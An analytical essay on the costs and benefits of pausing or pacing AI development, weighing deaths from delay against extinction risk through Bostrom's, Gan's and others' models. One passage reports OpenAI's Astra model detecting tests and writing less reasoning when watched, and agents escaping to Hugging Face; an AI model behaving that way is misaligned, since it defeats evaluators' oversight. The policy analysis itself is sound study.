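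Several colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said Coxon was correct and that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

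The same profile describes the hostile reactions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some AI enthusiasts saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favor the largest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is unlikely that he was trying to enrich Anthropic, although he still owned equity in OpenAI.

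Forlini (2026) complained instead that he failed to say what anyone should do. That is mostly fair, since "different conditions" could mean almost anything, but a person can reasonably warn of a danger without knowing how to stop it.

Cal Newport was angrier with the people who stayed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, he wrote that they believed they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He thought the danger came from one narrow kind of system, agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few checks, and that the companies could drop it while losing almost none of their projected revenue. If so, the fear of losing to a rival would be a poor excuse for building it. He is probably too optimistic about the revenue, because much of the appeal of agents to customers is that they can work for a long time unsupervised.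 It would be easier for the companies to remove the hacking tools and add checks.

Coxon conceded that his resignation would not slow the race by itself. Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher, but his testimony was harder to replace. More than 100 million people saw his posts within days. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development, and four days after the resignation Amodei published his plan to pace the frontier. It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused, because the summer's break-ins and the employees' July letter had already put pressure on the companies.

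Most people who resign in protest can't expect an audience like Coxon's. Jan Leike's warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better because the public had since turned against data centers. He adds that a belief can spread just because people keep hearing it, so Coxon's large audience is no evidence that he is right.

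Coxon and Hubinger could both have made the right choice, because they did different jobs. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would probably keep building the same models with someone less worried in charge of aligning them. Coxon had been making models more capable, and a friend had once urged him to leave pretraining for that reason. He stayed, assuming that governments would slow AI development if necessary.

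## What would be lost by going slower?

If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a delay will mean the deaths of people whom earlier cures would have saved. Unlike curiosity, saving those people is a reason to hurry, and it would remain one even if every developer agreed to slow down.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out this case in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play goes home healthy. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery, but the disease will kill him without it, so he needs to know how dangerous the operation is and whether a better surgeon will be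 available soon.

The comparison to surgery is a good one, except that a patient decides for himself, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including healthy children.

Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing down could also postpone abundant robotic labor and cures, though they still want the US government to prepare for a slowdown in case it becomes necessary. If only some countries slow down, the others gain on them. But Semafor's *View* argues that today's models could still support years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centers to run them. The loss from a slowdown would be whatever later models would have added to that, and nobody knows how much that is.

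### What a year's delay costs in lives

Deaths are easier to count. Suppose that a superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so a year's delay would cost 62 million lives, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8.2 billion. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than:

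62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0076, or about three-quarters of a percentage point

The break-even figure is slightly lower if the remaining risk is large. With a 25 percent chance of extinction, it is about 0.57 percentage points, because each person who died during the delay would have had a one-in-four chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway.

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

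| Deaths AI would prevent | Who counts | Fall in extinction risk that makes up for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | People now alive | 0.76 percentage points |
| Half | People now alive | 0.38 points |
| A tenth | People now alive | 0.08 points |
| All | Also 100 billion future people | 0.06 points |
| All | Also 10¹⁷ future people | 0.00000006 points |

"All" is surely too high, since it includes murders and car crashes. Some of the deaths are also preventable without superintelligence. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models could still transform medicine. But the estimate doesn't fall if new drugs need ten years of trials, because a year's delay moves the whole schedule back by a year and still leads to about one year's worth of preventable deaths.

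Counting lives also treats an old man's death as equal to a child's. That is reasonable if AI could make both young and healthy for centuries. If AI would add only 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left, the people who die during the delay would lose 20 years each, but everyone would lose 60 in a catastrophe. The break-even figure then falls to about 0.25 points.

Counting future people, as the last two rows do, makes the biggest difference. Adrian Kent gets 10¹⁷ by assuming that humanity lasts another billion years. With that many people at stake, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 1.6 billion. Some philosophers reply that people who never exist have lost nothing. But even someone who gives future people very little weight gets a break-even figure far below 0.76 points, because there could be so many of them.

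### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom counts only people now alive. He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

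(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97 percent risk. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, but launching later may be better. It also leaves out how the years are distributed. A plan to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass the same test, because the average would be 42 years per person. On LessWrong, a reader complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it in favor of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but that this view might be part of a more plausible one.

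The more useful version of the model is used to calculate how long to wait. It assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year and that people go on dying during the wait. The table gives the best waiting time for several cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
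| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

A long delay makes the most sense when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research reduces it very slowly, waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if research reduces it very quickly, only a short delay is needed.

Bostrom's assumptions imply a fairly simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

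(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). These numbers give a risk of about 19 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent is already close to that, so the wait is only eight months.

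But 2.5 percent is much too high a death rate for judging a short wait. Bostrom gets it by spreading the average person's 40 years evenly, as if a child were as likely to die this year as a great-grandmother. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number he gives himself. With the real rate of 0.76 percent, the same rule says to launch at a risk of 6 percent instead of 19. Starting from 20 percent, that takes about 11 years instead of eight months. (The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

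Bostrom's later refinements lengthen some waiting times and shorten others. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should usually wait less.

He also accepts that people's interests conflict, and thinks that giving priority to those who are old, sick or poor would favor speed. By the rule above, with risk falling 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old with nine years left should be willing to launch at a risk of about 51 percent. A ten-year-old with 65 years left should wait until the risk is 12 percent or less, but a launch for the 80-year-old would also affect the ten-year-old.

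### Hurry first, then wait?

Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to study, so he advises building it quickly and then pausing before launch, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after the system exists, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the system is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to build it as soon as possible and then wait 1.3 years before launching it.

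This would be an argument against slowing down now, but it requires a developer that has just built the most valuable machine in history to leave it unused for more than a year. Bostrom himself says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the leading developer is a few months ahead, and that a pause by one company ends when a competitor catches up. A system that needs 1.3 years of safety work may also be dangerous to keep in a laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though no one had released them as a product.

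It is also unclear how far AI is from the stage at which Bostrom would slow down. Amodei already calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. If superintelligence is only a year or so off, hurrying would save little time, and he and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to.

The advice changes more if the goal is humanity's survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk that something else, such as a war or a plague, destroys humanity during the wait. If that other risk is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk is down to about 1 percent, because until then each year of waiting lowers it by more than 0.1 percentage points. From 20 percent, that takes 28 years. In Bostrom's model of people now alive, the same starting risk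 and rate of progress gave a wait of eight months.

Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they make extinction less likely. Binder adds that people who care mostly about their own survival will take larger risks than are best for humanity. An AI developer who hopes to live to see the cures AI might bring has the same interest in their own survival.

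### Does waiting make AI safer?

All these calculations assume that the risk falls during the wait. But time does not make AI safer by itself.

Going slower can help by revealing whether to go on at all. Suppose a new technology has a 95 percent chance of being good. If it is good, expanding it brings a gain of 10, and if it is bad, an irreversible loss of 100. Expanding it now is worth 4.5 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). If waiting a year would reveal whether it is good but reduce the gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 8.55 (0.95 × 9). So it can be right to wait even when going ahead looks worthwhile on present evidence. If the year would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 3.55, and going ahead would be better.

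But people can learn some facts about a technology only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that learns both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass. Expansion is risky because the company cannot reverse it, and waiting delays the benefits. The company may also gain more than society does if all goes well, or suffer less if it goes badly, so it tends to want to move faster than it should.

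The two economists, both at MIT, propose that a regulator limit how far the company may expand the technology in each period, and adjust future limits as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning privately or how much it stands to gain. The company may go more slowly than the limit, but it will want to only when it has a reason to wait for more information. Under the paper's assumptions, the adjustable limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

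This is a good argument for pacing over a fixed pause, because pacing doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how long the world should wait. But the proof does not establish how fast is too fast, and the model includes only one company. A limit that is ideal for one developer could work badly if it let a more careless one overtake.

Evidence also has to affect what people do. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI held back its Astra model because of hacking risks, and safety testers then found that Astra recognized about half the time when it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The delay produced useful evidence that the usual tests were failing, but that evidence was a reason to keep waiting.

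### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two risks of more capable AI. A model in use may do harm in any month, so the first risk grows with time. The second comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far developers advance, regardless of how long they take. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so the total risk rises unless safety research improves in the meantime.

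During a complete pause, chips keep accumulating, so research goes faster afterward and the developer spends less time at the dangerous capability levels. The effect on the risk therefore depends on when the pause begins.

Suppose that a company's present model carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, and that the next stage of research would take six months at 3 percent a month. Pausing for six months before that stage adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so after the pause the dangerous stage takes about four and a half months. The shorter stage removes about 4.5 points of risk, far more than the pause added. If the company instead pauses at the end of the dangerous stage, six more months at 3 percent add about 17 points, and there is little research left to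 speed up.

If people learn nothing from a pause, an early one is better, but if they learn most from a finished system, Bostrom's late pause has some merit. Gan points out that a late pause cannot undo the danger of the months before it.

Advocates of slowing down want to use the time for safety research. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk below roughly 1 percent and to delay development by no more than a year, about as long as a rival would need to catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety work. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay would extend it to 30.

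One promising policy remains. The company does only safety research at first, then does the research it would have done had it gone at full speed. After a year, its computing power has quadrupled, so one eighth of it can do what half would have done before, and the company can use much of the rest for more safety research. In Gan's scenario, this can lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers would get nothing from the company for two years, though they would lose only 13 percent of the value of its services over five years.

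The result depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. If Gan's assumption is right, the company would need only seven and a half months of safety research before it restarted, and customers would lose about 4 percent over five years.

### When the pause ends

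The chips that accumulate during a pause also create the compute overhang that worried people in the debate over the 2023 letter. If computing power doubles every six months, companies have 16 times as much after two years. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, that computing power goes nine times as far. The first large model after the pause could then have the equivalent of 144 times the computation of the last one before it, and researchers would have had no intermediate models to study.

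Bostrom describes a worse case, in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary home computers and nobody can control them. A gradual restart would not help then, but it would in the milder case, because governments could allow each new training run to be only somewhat larger than the last. This is the kind of speed limit Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, but companies with idle chips would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

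In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (November 30, 2026), wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge increase in investment. That investment relies on momentum, and markets are easily frightened, as the recent crisis over Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, showed. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter," in which money leaves the field and is hard to attract again. wolajacy concludes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that the present may be the best chance to build it.

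The overhang and the winter are both plausible, but they can't both happen in full, because a large overhang requires companies to keep buying chips, and they would stop if investors fled. The essay also doesn't show that a winter would be permanent. By its own account, chips would keep improving, so superintelligence would presumably get cheaper to build until someone wanted to try again.

A pause could still become permanent for political reasons. Bostrom lists this among more than a dozen ways a pause might backfire. He also lists the risks that a national security exemption could move the work to the military, and that pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it would be more useful. Biology offers some evidence both ways on whether pauses become permanent. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended after seven months, but the suspension of risky pathogen research that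 President Trump ordered in 2025 led to lasting rules against funding some of it.

For people now alive, even a small chance that a pause becomes a permanent ban matters. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 15 percent. With Bostrom's life expectancies and the real death rate, the pause is worthwhile for them only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 5 percent. Counting future generations would change this calculation, because people could still have children and reconsider under a ban, unlike after extinction.

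### How long do advocates want to wait?

Amodei asks for only a year or two, mainly for alignment research but also to give people time to decide publicly how to use the technology. At 0.76 percentage points a year, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 points to be worthwhile. That is a small reduction from a starting risk of 25 percent, and it should be achievable if the research works at all.

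Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms only until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview in which he spoke for himself, he said that China could otherwise steal a half-finished superintelligence, and that the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three.

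According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a 50 percent chance of disaster at full speed and wants the pause to last until alignment is ready too, which is the harder condition to meet. He doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves. A pause that stopped them from improving might therefore delay that solution.

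The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a verified agreement between the United States and China, under which several companies in several countries would advance slowly and publish everything except their models' weights. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the delay would mean 12 more years of deaths that it might have prevented, up to about 740 million. To save as many people now alive, the plan would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 9 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is only 5 percent could not justify the delay for the sake of people now alive, even if the plan eliminated that risk.

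The plan doesn't assume that people would wait in poverty. In its scenario, the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* calls these figures absurd. They seem very high, but if the scenario is even partly right, most of the growth and many of the cures would come before superintelligence, and far fewer than 740 million people would die because of the delay.

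Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign for a worldwide ban, also want AI's benefits. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years trying to build AI as quickly as possible, and the two say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They reject the choice between gambling now and giving up forever, because they think rushing would kill everyone and so bring no benefits. But their treaty has no fixed end, so they have to rely on later governments to recognize when the ban is no longer needed and lift it.

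These people disagree more about the risk than about the value of the cures. In Bostrom's original model, if the risk starts at the AI Futures Project's 75 percent and safety research lowers it by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 13 years, until around 2040.
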